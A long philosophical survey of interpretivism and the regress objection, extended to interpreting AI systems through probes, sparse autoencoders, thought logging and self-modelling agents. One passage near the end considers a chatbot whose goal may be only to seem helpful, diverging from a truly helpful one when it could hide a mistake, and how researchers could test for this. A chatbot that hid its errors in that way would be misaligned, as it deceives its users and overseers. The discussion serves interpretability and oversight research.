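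This series might have an end that she never discovers. If the Plutonians are nobody's puppets, there is a fact about who is thinking, but she cannot be sure that she has found it. A regress of facts would be worse, because there would be nothing for her to discover.

Byrne thinks that interpretivists can avoid the regress in the evidence because the Martians are irrelevant. If we shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put it inside the body's head, he argues, our considered opinion of the body's mental life should stay the same. So if the body has no attitudes, that must be because of how the computer works, and we can tell the interpreter about that without mentioning anyone's thoughts. The argument depends on his judgement about the case, and someone who thinks it matters who is in control will not share it. It also does not stop the regress of facts, since the interpreter must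 have beliefs to use her evidence.

### Leaving the interpreter out

Lewis would stop that regress at the first step, because he holds that the assignment of attitudes that best meets his constraints is correct even if nobody ever works it out. Byrne says that Lewis is certainly not an interpretivist, and quotes him as asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", where "these facts" are Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings.

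Robert Williams holds a similar view in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). He accepts that the correct interpretation determines what people think, but he gives no role to an interpreter. His reason, which Ball (2022) quotes in *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, is that there would be "a morass of circularities" if each person's beliefs existed only relative to an interpreter's perspective and other people's attitudes partly made up that perspective.

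Bruno Mölder also does without the ideal interpreter, though he remains an interpretivist. In *Mind Ascribed* (2010), he argues that someone has a mental state when a correct, or "canonical", ascription of that state is available. His reply to critics, *Mind Re-ascribed*, denies that this makes mental states fictions and argues against explaining canonical ascription by what an ideal interpreter would say. If the standards for ascribing beliefs are enough to determine which ascriptions are canonical, the account doesn't need to mention an interpreter who has beliefs. Mölder would still have to explain why those standards are the right ones, and if he appealed to the beliefs of the people who follow them, he would bring the interpreter back.

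Lewis faces a similar difficulty about what makes one assignment better than another. Goldman's example of tables counts against Lewis's preference for natural properties, and Ball adds another example, based on Noam Chomsky's work. Seawater contains far more besides H₂O than tea does, yet we call seawater "water" and don't call tea "water". Chomsky holds that what counts as water depends on "special human interests and concerns". If he is right, natural properties alone won't explain why Karl's thought about his drink is a thought about tea.

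The relevant interests could be Karl's own. Ball thinks that if a lion could talk, a correct interpretation of it would have to respect the lion's interests, not ours. But interests include desires, and the best assignment was supposed to determine Karl's desires. Lewis could answer that the assignment determines Karl's desires and thoughts together. He would then need to show, without relying on what human interpreters find natural, that the result is the one we would recognise, in which Karl wants tea and thinks about tea.

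### Dennett's patterns

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. We can use its physical make-up (the *physical stance*) or what we know about how it is designed to work (the *design stance*). A chess computer is too complicated for either to help its opponent much, so the opponent does better to ask what a player with the computer's goals and information would do. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*.

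In 1971 Dennett treated the success of the intentional strategy as a purely practical matter. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes him as saying that we can settle it without asking whether the object "really" has beliefs. If attributing beliefs were only a practical matter, there might be no facts about belief for a regress to threaten. Dennett later made a bolder claim in *True Believers*. According to Byrne, he held there that to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy reliably predicts.

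This could stop the regress, because a pattern in someone's behaviour can exist before anybody uses it to make predictions. Ball describes a defence of Dennett by Tadeusz Zawidzki that develops this point. Natural selection favours creatures that pursue their goals effectively, so many creatures behave in such patterns. It also favours interpreters who track real patterns, since spurious ones wouldn't help them. An interpreter's own behaviour has a pattern of this kind, which other interpreters can track. Zawidzki says that the stance is "recursively applicable", but that nothing exists at any stage except patterns of behaviour and dispositions, so no interpreter's thoughts have to come first.

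The objection is that many things show predictable patterns, including tides and clocks, and Dennett has to say which patterns amount to beliefs. If they are the ones people find it useful to describe in terms of belief, then facts about belief depend on what people find useful, and Williams's complaint applies. Zawidzki answers that developmental psychologists have identified a naturally occurring kind of system that interprets others, and that the relevant patterns are the ones such systems detect. This lets him point to the patterns without first defining belief. But he still has to refer to interpreters to specify which patterns he means, so the account is circular as an explanation of what belief is, even if the patterns don't depend on anyone.

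Dennett also admits that two interpretations of a person might predict her behavior equally well yet disagree about some of her beliefs, and he says that no deeper fact would then decide between them. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, thinks this happens much more often than Dennett allows. He imagines a Catholic parishioner who has told her Bible study group that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". Her deacon concludes that she disbelieves in the resurrection, while her priest, who sees her at Mass every Sunday, concludes that she believes in it. The two agree about how she behaves and what she is thinking and feeling at any moment. Dennett would side with whichever of them predicts her behavior better in the long run. Curry argues that people use many different standards for attributing beliefs, so each attribution may be true relative to the model of belief it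 relies on.

This looks like the relativism that Williams feared, since the priest's model is part of the priest's own mind. But Curry also distinguishes the *attitudes* of belief that people attribute to one another in daily life from the *cognitive states* that scientists identify by their function. A person's cognitive states don't depend on how others interpret her. If the priest's model consists of such states, the parishioner's attitude can depend on it without a further interpreter. The drawback is that interpretivism no longer covers everything we might call a belief, because it leaves out the states that end the regress.

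### Davidson's triangle

Curry reports that Davidson would have told the priest and the deacon that at least one of them was wrong. Davidson thinks people who interpret one another must recognise that they share a world, and that there is a public truth about it, including about what each of them believes.

The argument starts from the fact that Karl's saying "Es regnet" has several causes, including the rain, the light reaching his eyes and the signals in his optic nerves. Something has to make his words about the rain rather than one of the other causes. In a passage that Byrne quotes, Davidson argues that a single creature's responses, however complex, can't settle whether it is reacting to events at a distance or to events on its skin. Now suppose a second creature responds both to Karl and to the weather. Light from the rain reaches both creatures' eyes, so the two chains of causes meet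 at the rain when we trace them backwards. Davidson invoked this *triangulation* to explain how a child learns to mean *dog* by "dog".

Applied to the regress, this idea implies that no one has to be the first interpreter. Two creatures react to each other and to their surroundings, and both begin to think as these exchanges develop into communication. Each one's beliefs then depend on the other's, but both creatures' beliefs develop from reactions that are not yet beliefs.

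Curry describes triangulation as something that two interpreters do while reflecting on their own and each other's beliefs. Triangulation can't begin this way, since the interpreters would already need beliefs. Davidson therefore needs an earlier and simpler stage, and in *The Emergence of Thought* he acknowledges that we have no good vocabulary for what lies between mindless reaction and thought. Ellis worries more generally about how Davidson draws conclusions about belief from what a successful interpreter would have to do. According to Ellis, Davidson is confident from the start that minds are open to interpretation, and nothing he says about interpretation independently supports this.

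Byrne objects that the argument's conclusion is "truly extraordinary". If nobody has ever overheard him say "chair", it seems to follow that nothing settles what he means by it. Davidson could reply that a second person *would* have responded to chairs along with him. But this undercuts the argument, because a hypothetical partner could equally settle what an entirely solitary creature means. Davidson might do better to say that someone who has triangulated with others over tables and dogs can go on to use a new word alone. This limits his claim to how thought begins, but that is enough to answer the regress.

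### Dogs, infants and the concept of belief

Davidson also held that a creature can't have beliefs unless it has the concept of belief. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he based his argument for this on surprise. Suppose a woman believes there is a coin in her pocket, empties it and finds nothing. Davidson thought that if she is surprised, she has noticed a contrast between what she believed and what turned out to be true, so she must understand that a belief can be false. He held that a creature can be surprised in this way if and only if it has beliefs. He also held that it could acquire the idea of a truth independent of its own beliefs only through communication.

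On this view, a dog that barks at the foot of a tree doesn't believe that the cat went up it, though Davidson allowed that we may have no better way to explain the dog's behavior than to say it does. Infants who have not learned to communicate have no beliefs either. If children acquired the concept of false belief only at about four, as psychologists once commonly thought, even three-year-olds who can talk would have no beliefs. Davidson could avoid this result by accepting newer evidence that infants have the concept, or by holding that being corrected at an early age is enough to give a child the concept.

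Davidson's claim also affects the distinction between having attitudes and attributing them to oneself, on which most replies to premise (1) of the regress objection rely. If he is right, an interpreter can't even believe that it is raining unless she can think of beliefs as beliefs. But she needs only the ability to do this, and need not have used it on herself before she interprets Karl. And if she acquires the concept of belief along with her first beliefs, she doesn't need one belief before she can have the next.

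Davidson's argument from surprise is questionable. The woman could think "There is a coin in here", then "There is no coin in here", and be startled by the change while thinking only about her pocket. She need not have thought of her expectation *as* an expectation. Davidson could insist that real surprise involves more than this, but then it is less clear why every creature with beliefs must be capable of it. A dog might have beliefs without ever being surprised in that sense.

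### Stopping at consciousness

The remaining reply is that some mental states are about things without any interpreter, because they are conscious. In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program* (2013), Kriegel describes a group of philosophers who hold that intentionality originates in conscious experience and that everything else gets its intentionality from there. He contrasts them with Dennett, for whom *all* intentionality is derived.

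One of their arguments, from Charles Siewert, concerns perception. If something looks square to you and nothing around you is square, your experience is inaccurate. According to Siewert, what the experience is like is enough to make it accurate or inaccurate, and nobody has to interpret it first. Another argument draws on Quine's rabbit example. Whenever a state of someone's brain responds to rabbits, it also responds to undetached rabbit parts, so the response alone can't determine which of these he is thinking about. Defenders of the view argue that only the conscious character of his thought can determine this.

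An obvious objection is that people have many unconscious beliefs. *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, a post on the Brains blog, calls the approach a "nonstarter" as a general theory for this reason. Defenders of the approach have several answers. John Searle holds that an unconscious belief is about something because it could become conscious. Kriegel prefers a version of interpretivism restricted to unconscious states. On this view, Karl believes while asleep that umbrellas keep off rain because the best conscious interpretation of him would include that belief. Since the interpretation is conscious, it needs no interpreter of its own, and the regress ends after one step. The interpreter must have a conscious thought about Karl, but she doesn't have to attribute that thought to herself.

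On this answer, what it is like for the interpreter to think her thought must be enough to give it the content that Karl believes that umbrellas keep off rain. That content is much more abstract than the look of a square, and Carruthers's question about what it feels like to judge that today is Tuesday applies here too. Some defenders reply with an example of Galen Strawson's, in which two people listen to the news in French and only one understands the language. They hear the same sounds but have different experiences, which suggests that understanding affects what experience is like. It doesn't follow that every thought has a distinctive conscious character, or that this character determines what the thought is about. Kriegel needs both to be true of the interpreter's thought if the series is to stop there.

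## Interpreting an AI system

A large language model is a neural network (a program made of many simple connected units) trained to predict text. Given "The cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude writes its answers by choosing a likely piece, adding it to the text and running the network again. Its developers also train it to give answers that people or other AI systems rate highly.

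Someone who wants to know what an AI system believes and wants is in the radical interpreter's position. Lewis admitted that interpreting Karl was no "real-life task", because nobody has all the physical facts about a person. But Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that researchers can know nearly everything about an AI system's computations and about what it would do in other conditions. The interpreter of an AI system must also decide what to count as the target, a choice that never came up with Karl.

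### Network, conversation or character

Thousands of people can use the same network at once. One user writes that it is raining in Vienna and asks what to wear, and the chatbot recommends an umbrella. Another writes at the same moment that the sky there is clear, and the chatbot recommends sunglasses. If the target of interpretation is the whole network, it seems to believe both that it is raining in Vienna and that it isn't, but there is no conflict if the target is a single conversation. A third user asks the chatbot to play a ship's surgeon of 1750, who explains that bad air causes malaria. The surgeon seems to believe this, although in other conversations the same network correctly says that mosquitoes spread the disease.

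In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a Simons Foundation talk abstract, Chalmers describes the thing we talk to as a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* explains the idea with an online shopping cart. Several machines around the world may run the cart, but the customer deals with a single cart that keeps its contents. A conversation likewise continues when a different machine takes over, provided that the new machine receives the earlier text. *The Artificial Self* argues that an AI's boundary can coherently be drawn around the single instance, the model or the persona. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein direct questions about representing the world mainly at the network, and questions about action mainly at the chatbot built on it.

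The choice affects which evidence is relevant. A network has *weights*, the settings that training produces and every conversation shares, and *activations*, the temporary activity that a particular text produces. Chalmers expects lasting beliefs to be in the weights and current judgements in the activations. While the network is writing the surgeon's lines, its activations might mark "bad air causes malaria" as false. One interpreter could then be right that the network disbelieves the claim, and another that the surgeon believes it.

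The interpreter's own attitudes, in the form of purposes, guide her choice of what to study. An engineer who worries about what the network might do in any conversation has reason to study what all its conversations share, while a user who wonders whether the advice he received took account of the rain has reason to study only that conversation. Neither has to state a purpose to be guided by it. An interpreter may also choose badly out of habit, since every person she has interpreted had one body and one memory.

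### Why one's own mind is a poor model

Goldman's process-driven simulation works only if the interpreter starts in states like the target's and the same kind of process drives them both. She can't assume either about a language model. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, list some of the differences between AI systems and people. The units of an artificial network are made of different material from our neurons and process their inputs differently. AI systems also lack our senses and emotions, and they have no childhood.

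An interpreter who tries to simulate an AI system first has trouble choosing the inputs. A network that receives only text doesn't see rain or have a body to keep dry, so she can't use perception and basic likings, the starting points Goldman suggested for people. She can also misjudge what the network receives as text. Language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", and *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a limit on perception. The interpreter imagines looking at ten letters, but the network may have received three units, "str", "aw" and "berry".

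Heal's co-cognition, in which the interpreter only thinks about the same subject matter as the target, is less vulnerable to the regress objection. The interpreter can predict that a chatbot will say Maria likes pasta by drawing that conclusion herself from the premises about Italians. But she can also predict that a pocket calculator will show 51 for 17 × 3 by doing the multiplication herself, assuming only that the calculator multiplies correctly.

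An interpreter who predicts a model's answer by thinking through the question herself will be misled where the model gets it wrong. Grzankowski and his colleagues discuss a riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models still gave this answer when people changed the riddle so that the mother had died, or stressed that the surgeon was a man. Someone who had thought about the altered riddle would have predicted a different reply.

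Fluent language hides these differences. People much like the interpreter wrote most of the text that the network learned from, so she can often predict what it writes by imagining what she would say next. Her success shows that she resembles those writers and that the network continues their text well, but not that the process producing the words resembles hers. She also gets no warning when she reaches a subject on which the two differ.

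This makes the regress objection harder to answer for machines than for Karl. A reliabilist could accept Goldman's rule that other people are psychologically like oneself, because it generally works for people. There is no such record for language models. If a critic asks an interpreter why she applies the rule to a chatbot, she will have to say how it is like her, and so what she is like, which is self-attribution and makes premise (1) true of her. She can avoid this by replacing simulation with a method that doesn't rely on likeness.

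Grzankowski and his colleagues in effect take the second course. They agree that when we meet a person face to face, we can start from our own case and notice the resemblance, and that a chatbot gives us less evidence. But they think a long conversation showing coherence and knowledge is a good reason to attribute a mind to the chatbot, unless we find a special reason not to. The psychologist Stevan Harnad made the same point about a lifelong pen-pal you have never seen.

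### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers proposes to continue Lewis's project with computational facts in place of physical ones. The task is to solve for a network's attitudes given its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. He calls this *propositional interpretability*. Much existing research looks for concepts inside networks, but he argues that finding concepts isn't enough. A system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Finding the proposition isn't enough either, because a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

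The long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's attitudes. In Chalmers's miniature example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A fuller log would link each entry to the reasons behind it and to the mechanism that produced it. No log could be complete, because anything that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. The choice of entries therefore depends on the interpreter's interests, as the choice of target did.

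To fill in the log, researchers need principles that connect activity with content, and Chalmers finds two kinds in philosophical theories of representation. *Information* principles are based on what causes a state. If a unit becomes active when there are cats in the picture, that suggests it represents cats. *Use* principles are based on the state's effects.

One method that relies on use starts with a network that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers scramble the network's activity for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer gives this answer, then restore the activity piece by piece to find which layer brings the answer back. Adjusting that layer can make the network complete the sentence with "Rome" and generate advice to fly there to visit the tower. But the altered network doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", which is odd if it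 now believes that the tower is in Rome.

Another method, the *sparse auto-encoder*, is better at finding things that nobody thought to look for. It is a second network that rewrites the first one's activity so that only a few units are active at a time. In a 2024 study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest auto-encoder had 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at once. Just under half of the units seemed to have a recognisable meaning, as judged by Claude itself. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers increased its activity, Claude kept bringing up the bridge. However, the units mostly represent concepts, and a list of active concepts is not yet a log of beliefs and goals.

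### Training a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that someone trains on another network's internal activity. To look for beliefs, an experimenter would do the following:

1. Write a set of sentences and label each one true or false.
2. Give the sentences to the language model and record its activations at one layer, which form a long list of numbers for each sentence.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels from the numbers alone. It never receives the sentences.
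4. Test it on sentences that she kept out of the training.

In the best-known success, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could then use the model's activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, or about one wrong square per board. Correlations of this kind are easy to find, so the researchers also intervened. When they changed the activity for a black piece on a certain square to the activity for a white one, the model began to produce moves that suited a white piece there.

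In Othello, the rules determine which label is correct. For ordinary sentences, the experimenter has to decide which are true. She labels "Paris is in France" as true because she believes that Paris is in France, and if she is wrong about some city, that label will be wrong. But she is making a judgment about Paris, not judging "I believe that Paris is in France", and she could copy all her labels from an atlas. The method therefore uses her beliefs without requiring her to attribute any to herself.

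Probes for truth have done worse than the Othello probes when researchers tried them on new kinds of sentence. Azaria and Mitchell described a probe trained on affirmative statements in *The internal state of an LLM knows when it's lying* (2023). Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that its success did not carry over to negated statements, as Friedman and Duede recount in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026).

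As a simplified example, suppose the network's activity contains two numbers. The first, *g*, is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. The second, *m*, is 1 when the sentence mentions a city together with its own country and −1 when it doesn't. The two always agree in affirmative sentences, so a probe trained only on those could use either number, or both, and still classify them correctly. Suppose the probe learns to compute *g* + 2*m* and labels a sentence true whenever the total is above zero.

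| Sentence | *g* | *m* | *g* + 2*m* | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 3 | True (right) |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | −3 | False (right) |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | −1 | False (wrong) |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | 1 | True (wrong) |

The probe classifies every affirmative sentence correctly and every negated one incorrectly. It has mostly learned to detect which words belong together. If the experimenter adds negated sentences to the training set, *m* no longer predicts the labels well, and the probe has to rely on *g*.

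Later research found something similar in real networks. According to Friedman and Duede, Bürger and colleagues identified two directions in the networks' activity that track truth, one that generalises to new topics and another that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. Marks and Tegmark (2024) argued that sufficiently large models have a clear internal structure for truth that carries over from one set of sentences to another. The failure on negation is therefore stronger evidence against the early probe than against the models it was testing. Even so, Friedman and Duede find no consensus on whether such models have beliefs.

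They also worry that a probe may pick up something that merely tends to accompany truth, such as being common knowledge or believed by experts. The experimenter can test for some of these by including popular mistakes, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. But she can't test for her own mistakes, because she will unknowingly mislabel any sentence she is wrong about. She therefore can't tell from her data whether the network tracks the truth or what people like her believe. This limits how far anyone can check such a probe, and to remove the limit she would need to learn more about the world rather than examine her own mind.

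Goals are harder to probe for than beliefs, because an experimenter can label a sentence as true without knowing anything about the network, but she can't label an outcome as one the network wants without already knowing some of its desires. Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious how to extend probes to goals without independent information of this kind. If she sorted outcomes into good and bad by her own judgment, a probe trained on those labels could show that the network distinguishes what she likes from what she doesn't, but not what the network is trying to bring about.

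### Belief and acceptance

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for counting a system's internal states as beliefs: the states should generally be true, fit together, occur across many topics, and guide what the system does. Friedman and Duede object that another attitude, acceptance, could meet these conditions nearly as well. During a trial, a barrister may *accept* that her client is innocent, and reason and act on that assumption, without believing it. Acceptances guide action and have to be fairly consistent with one another, so a probe might respond to them just as it responds to beliefs.

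Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change, whereas acceptances shift with the stakes. An interpreter might ask a chatbot to assume that a bridge can carry ten tonnes and calculate some loads, then mention that a real lorry is about to cross. If the chatbot now asks who inspected the bridge, it had probably only accepted the figure. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to observe behaviour across many settings, and that even perfect access to a network's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out what it desires.

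Goldstein and Levinstein put more trust in internal evidence. They admit that behavioural evidence about language models is limited, but say that "we have perfect internal access" to them. The two positions are closer than they look, because an experimenter training a probe to separate belief from acceptance would need labelled examples of each, and she would have to get those by watching how the chatbot behaves when the stakes change. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't identify a goal, since any goal fits any behaviour given a suitable planner. So it is sensible to use behaviour to work out what an internal state is, and then use that state to choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well.

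### Standards made for humans

The standards that interpreters apply to Karl grew out of thinking about people. Cappelen and Dever argue that theories of content have the same bias. In their example, Lucie applies for a mortgage and a program called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550, which is too low. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Her bank shows her a network with ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, and she can find nothing about credit in it. With different training data, the same network could have been used to guess people's favourite films.

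Cappelen and Dever think that Lucie is looking in the wrong place. A banknote's value depends on what people do with it, so studying its molecules won't explain why it is valuable. They hold that content likewise depends partly on a system's history and surroundings, a view philosophers call *externalism*. But existing versions of externalism describe creatures like us. In one version, a man's visual experience represents a snake partly because his ancestors survived by recognising snakes. AI systems have no such ancestors. Cappelen and Dever therefore recommend *anthropocentric abstraction*, removing the details that apply only to humans while keeping enough of the theory to say something definite. Goldstein and Levinstein in effect do this when they argue that training can take the place of natural selection, because it also preserves states that carry useful information.

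To guide the abstraction, Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing the interpretation that gives the *interpreter* the most knowledge, whereas Williamson proposed maximising the target's. Suppose that SmartCredit gives low scores to 100 people, of whom 80 later fail to repay a loan and 30 follow fans of French film online. If Lucie's bank reads a low score as "won't repay", it gets 80 true beliefs. If it reads the score as "follows fans of French film", it gets 30. The first reading is better, at least if the bank's true beliefs amount to knowledge rather than luck.

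This standard mentions the interpreter even more directly than charity does, but the bank can apply it by looking at loans, without listing what it knows. More seriously, the standard is too generous. Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* describes a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like the English word "rain". People could learn about the weather from the croak, but the frog has not said anything in English.

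### New names

Lederman and Mahowald also offer an argument that language models have attitudes. They first defend, up to a point, the opposite view that a model is like a library or a photocopier and only passes on what people have written. A photocopy of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" refers to Shakespeare because the original did, even if the page blew into the machine by accident. A model's new sentences can also get their meaning from human text, because the model takes its words from that text and reliably combines them in ways people can understand.

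New names are a problem for the library view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and describe him under an invented name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed when the Terror ended. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but that reference can't come from the training data if nobody there had used the name for him. A model could also draw a new picture with typed characters and name its parts, which did not exist before.

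Perhaps the reference comes from some other human being. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who rated the model's answers, but models trained without such ratings can apparently produce meaningful text too. They also consider the model's makers, but two teams might build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's copy produced meaningful text. The intention might come from the user who wrote the prompt, but a random process could have generated the same prompt. The remaining candidate is the reader, but this raises the same problem as the frog. There would be no puzzle if the model itself intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. Anyone who accepts interpretivism can say that it did, because the hypothesis that it has beliefs and intentions predicts much of its behaviour well and is far easier to use than an account of its computations.

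The argument depends on the judgement that the name really refers. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* rejects that judgement, arguing that words need the right kind of intentions behind them and that language models can't plausibly have these. On this view, a model's words only *seem* to mean something, though we can still learn true things from its output.

### The case against machine attitudes

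Sceptics can make a stronger argument from how the models learn. Suppose that a chatbot writes, "I'm so glad the rain has stopped." People often write sentences like this, and developers trained the network to continue text as people would, so the chatbot would write the sentence whether or not it was glad. Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, so the sentence is no evidence that the chatbot is glad. The same seems to hold for everything a chatbot writes about its beliefs, hopes and plans. The argument does not apply to Karl when he says "Es regnet", because nobody has selected him for sounding like a man who believes that it is raining.

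The sceptic can treat the internal evidence in the same way. A network that predicts human writing well must represent what writers believe, and well-informed writers mostly say true things. A truth probe could therefore be detecting part of the network's model of those writers, rather than beliefs of its own. An atlas also carries information about where Paris is without believing anything. The sceptic can add that the apparent attitudes break down in ways that human beliefs don't, as they did with the altered riddle.

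Grzankowski and his colleagues reply that "it only predicts the next word" describes the training too broadly to rule out much. Continuing "2 + 2 =" correctly is an arithmetic task, and a network might learn arithmetic because that helps it predict. Explanations at different levels can also both be true. We still say that Karl wants to stay dry after someone describes his neurons. People also make mistakes similar to those of language models. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah.

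These replies work better for some attitudes than for others. A network has to use information about the board to choose good moves in Othello, and the interventions show that it does. It is hard to explain this as imitation of writers, since the network was trained only on moves. By contrast, a language model that already has a good model of human writers would not predict text any better if it were also glad about the weather. Grzankowski and his colleagues concede much of this for reports of conscious experience, and defend only attributions of less demanding states, such as belief, desire and knowledge.

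The evidence for desires may still be the weakest. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence that language models represent the world to be quite strong, but they call the evidence for stable dispositions to act inconclusive, although the way models behave in games suggests that they pursue goals. An interpreter who follows them can attribute some beliefs to a model with fair confidence, but should be more cautious about attributing desires.

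### Quasi-beliefs and rival logs

Chalmers avoids the dispute with his *quasi-interpretivism*. As Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, this view uses the interpretivist's definition of belief only to define a new term. A system has a *quasi-belief* that *p* if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something that believes *p*. Chalmers doesn't say whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. An engineer can therefore say that a chatbot quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux, and predict which commands it will use, without deciding whether the chatbot has beliefs.

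The definition of quasi-belief also avoids the regress objection to interpretivism, in which each interpreter's beliefs depend on a further interpreter. A chatbot's quasi-beliefs depend on how someone could interpret it, but the interpreter has ordinary beliefs, which are a different kind of state. The definition leaves open what ordinary beliefs consist in, so it doesn't require a second interpreter.

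Whether a system counts as interpretable still depends on the method of interpretation. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, convinced some users that it understood them. Lederman and Mahowald say that describing it as a table of stored replies predicts its behaviour, including its mistakes, better than attributing beliefs to it does, so an interpretivist should deny that it has beliefs. A method that did not compare rival explanations might credit ELIZA with quasi-beliefs about its users' mothers.

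*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, uses this kind of dependence to object to thought logging. Several incompatible sets of attitudes may fit everything about a system equally well, as Quine and Davidson argued about speakers. If so, there is no single sequence of beliefs and goals to recover, and the log will reflect choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or find constraints strict enough to pick out one set of attitudes.

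How much this matters depends on how the rival logs differ. Suppose that one log gives a chatbot the goal of helping its users and another gives it the goal of seeming helpful to them. Both may fit every conversation so far, but they predict different behavior when the chatbot could hide a mistake, and researchers can test this by creating such a situation. Other logs might differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, and then the interpreter would just need to say which scale she is using. The worrying cases are those where two logs predict the same observations in every possible situation, but one describes a system that we would trust and the other a system that we wouldn't. An interpreter who can't rule out such a case should at least record the standard she applied. She can do that by describing her method, without making any claim about what she believes or wants.

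## Using an AI system as simulator, interpreter or witness to itself

An engineer who doubts her own interpretation of an AI system might have a machine do part of the work. She could build an agent that predicts other agents by running its own decision-making, train a language model to describe another network's activity in English, or question the system itself. In each case, the regress objection might apply instead to the machine or to whoever interprets its output.

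### Agents that predict others with their own policy

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) implements the simulation theory as a program. Two agents learn by reinforcement to move around a small grid, each with a goal that the other can't observe. An agent's *policy* is a neural network that takes in the layout of the grid, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other's goal, and gives a probability for each possible move.

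In one of their games, the grid holds four orange, four cyan and four red coins, and each agent has a colour, say orange for one and cyan for the other. Both receive the same reward, which is the square of the number of orange coins they collect between them, plus the square for cyan, minus the square for red. Four orange and four cyan coins earn them 16 + 16 = 32. If two of the cyan coins had been red, they would earn only 16 + 4 − 4 = 16. The orange agent therefore does better if it can work out its partner's colour:

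1. It starts by giving all three colours equal weight.
2. Its partner moves, perhaps towards a cyan coin.
3. The orange agent runs its own policy from its partner's square. It puts its guess where its own goal would normally go, and its own goal, orange, where the guess about a partner would go.
4. It compares the result with the move its partner made, and adjusts the guess to make that move more likely. It repeats this ten times.
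5. It runs its policy in the usual way, with the best guess as its partner's goal, and makes its own move.

Agents that did this collected clearly more coins of their partner's colour than of the useless colour. Agents of three other designs collected both colours equally, although two of those designs could predict the partner's next move about half the time. In a competitive game over scarce ingredients, the self-modelling agents won about 75 to 80 per cent of the time against these designs. Their lead was smaller in a game where one player must hold a door open for the other, because an agent could use its policy to model its partner only after learning both roles. Across the three games, the self-modelling agents settled on the right goal in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of episodes.

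Raileanu and her colleagues describe the agent as asking "what would be my goal if I had acted as the other player had?" Although this sounds like a question about oneself, the program answers it by running its policy with a different goal in place, without forming a judgement about itself. This is *using* the policy in the sense that matters for premise (1) of the regress objection.

Step 3 is the most likely place to find self-attribution, since the agent enters its own goal into its model of its partner. But the agent only copies a value from one input to another. It doesn't have to discover its goal, by simulation or otherwise, because the game supplied it at the start. Copying the goal also builds in a mistake that people make, which is to treat a partner as knowing a goal that is in fact hidden. The input regress doesn't arise either, because the agent starts with an even guess and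 corrects it using its partner's moves.

Much of this success comes from the design. The programmers supplied the list of possible goals and told the agent which object on the grid was the other player. They also built both players alike, which automatically meets Goldman's requirement that the same kind of process drive simulator and target. A critic can also deny that the agent attributes anything, since it has a value that changes its moves but arguably no concept of wanting. The experiment is a counterexample to premise (1) only if attributing a goal can consist in representing it and acting on it. If attribution requires more than that, the experiment shows that an agent can anticipate another without self-attribution.

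### Agents with different goals

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) points out that using one's own policy to judge another agent assumes that the two have similar tasks. The agent in that work instead applies its own estimate of how good a situation is to the other agent's situation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) describes a similar method, which also doesn't require the other agent to act optimally. But both methods measure what a situation would be worth to the agent doing the estimating. If that agent had learned to value rain, it would count Karl's soaking as a benefit to him. It would make the same error as a person who projects her own tastes, without having any opinion about what its own tastes are.

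In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) no longer tell the system which parts of its surroundings are agents. Any event could then be an agent's action, so they ask how a system could tell that an apple didn't *want* to fall off the table. They propose treating something as an agent if a variation on the system's own decision-making predicts what it does.

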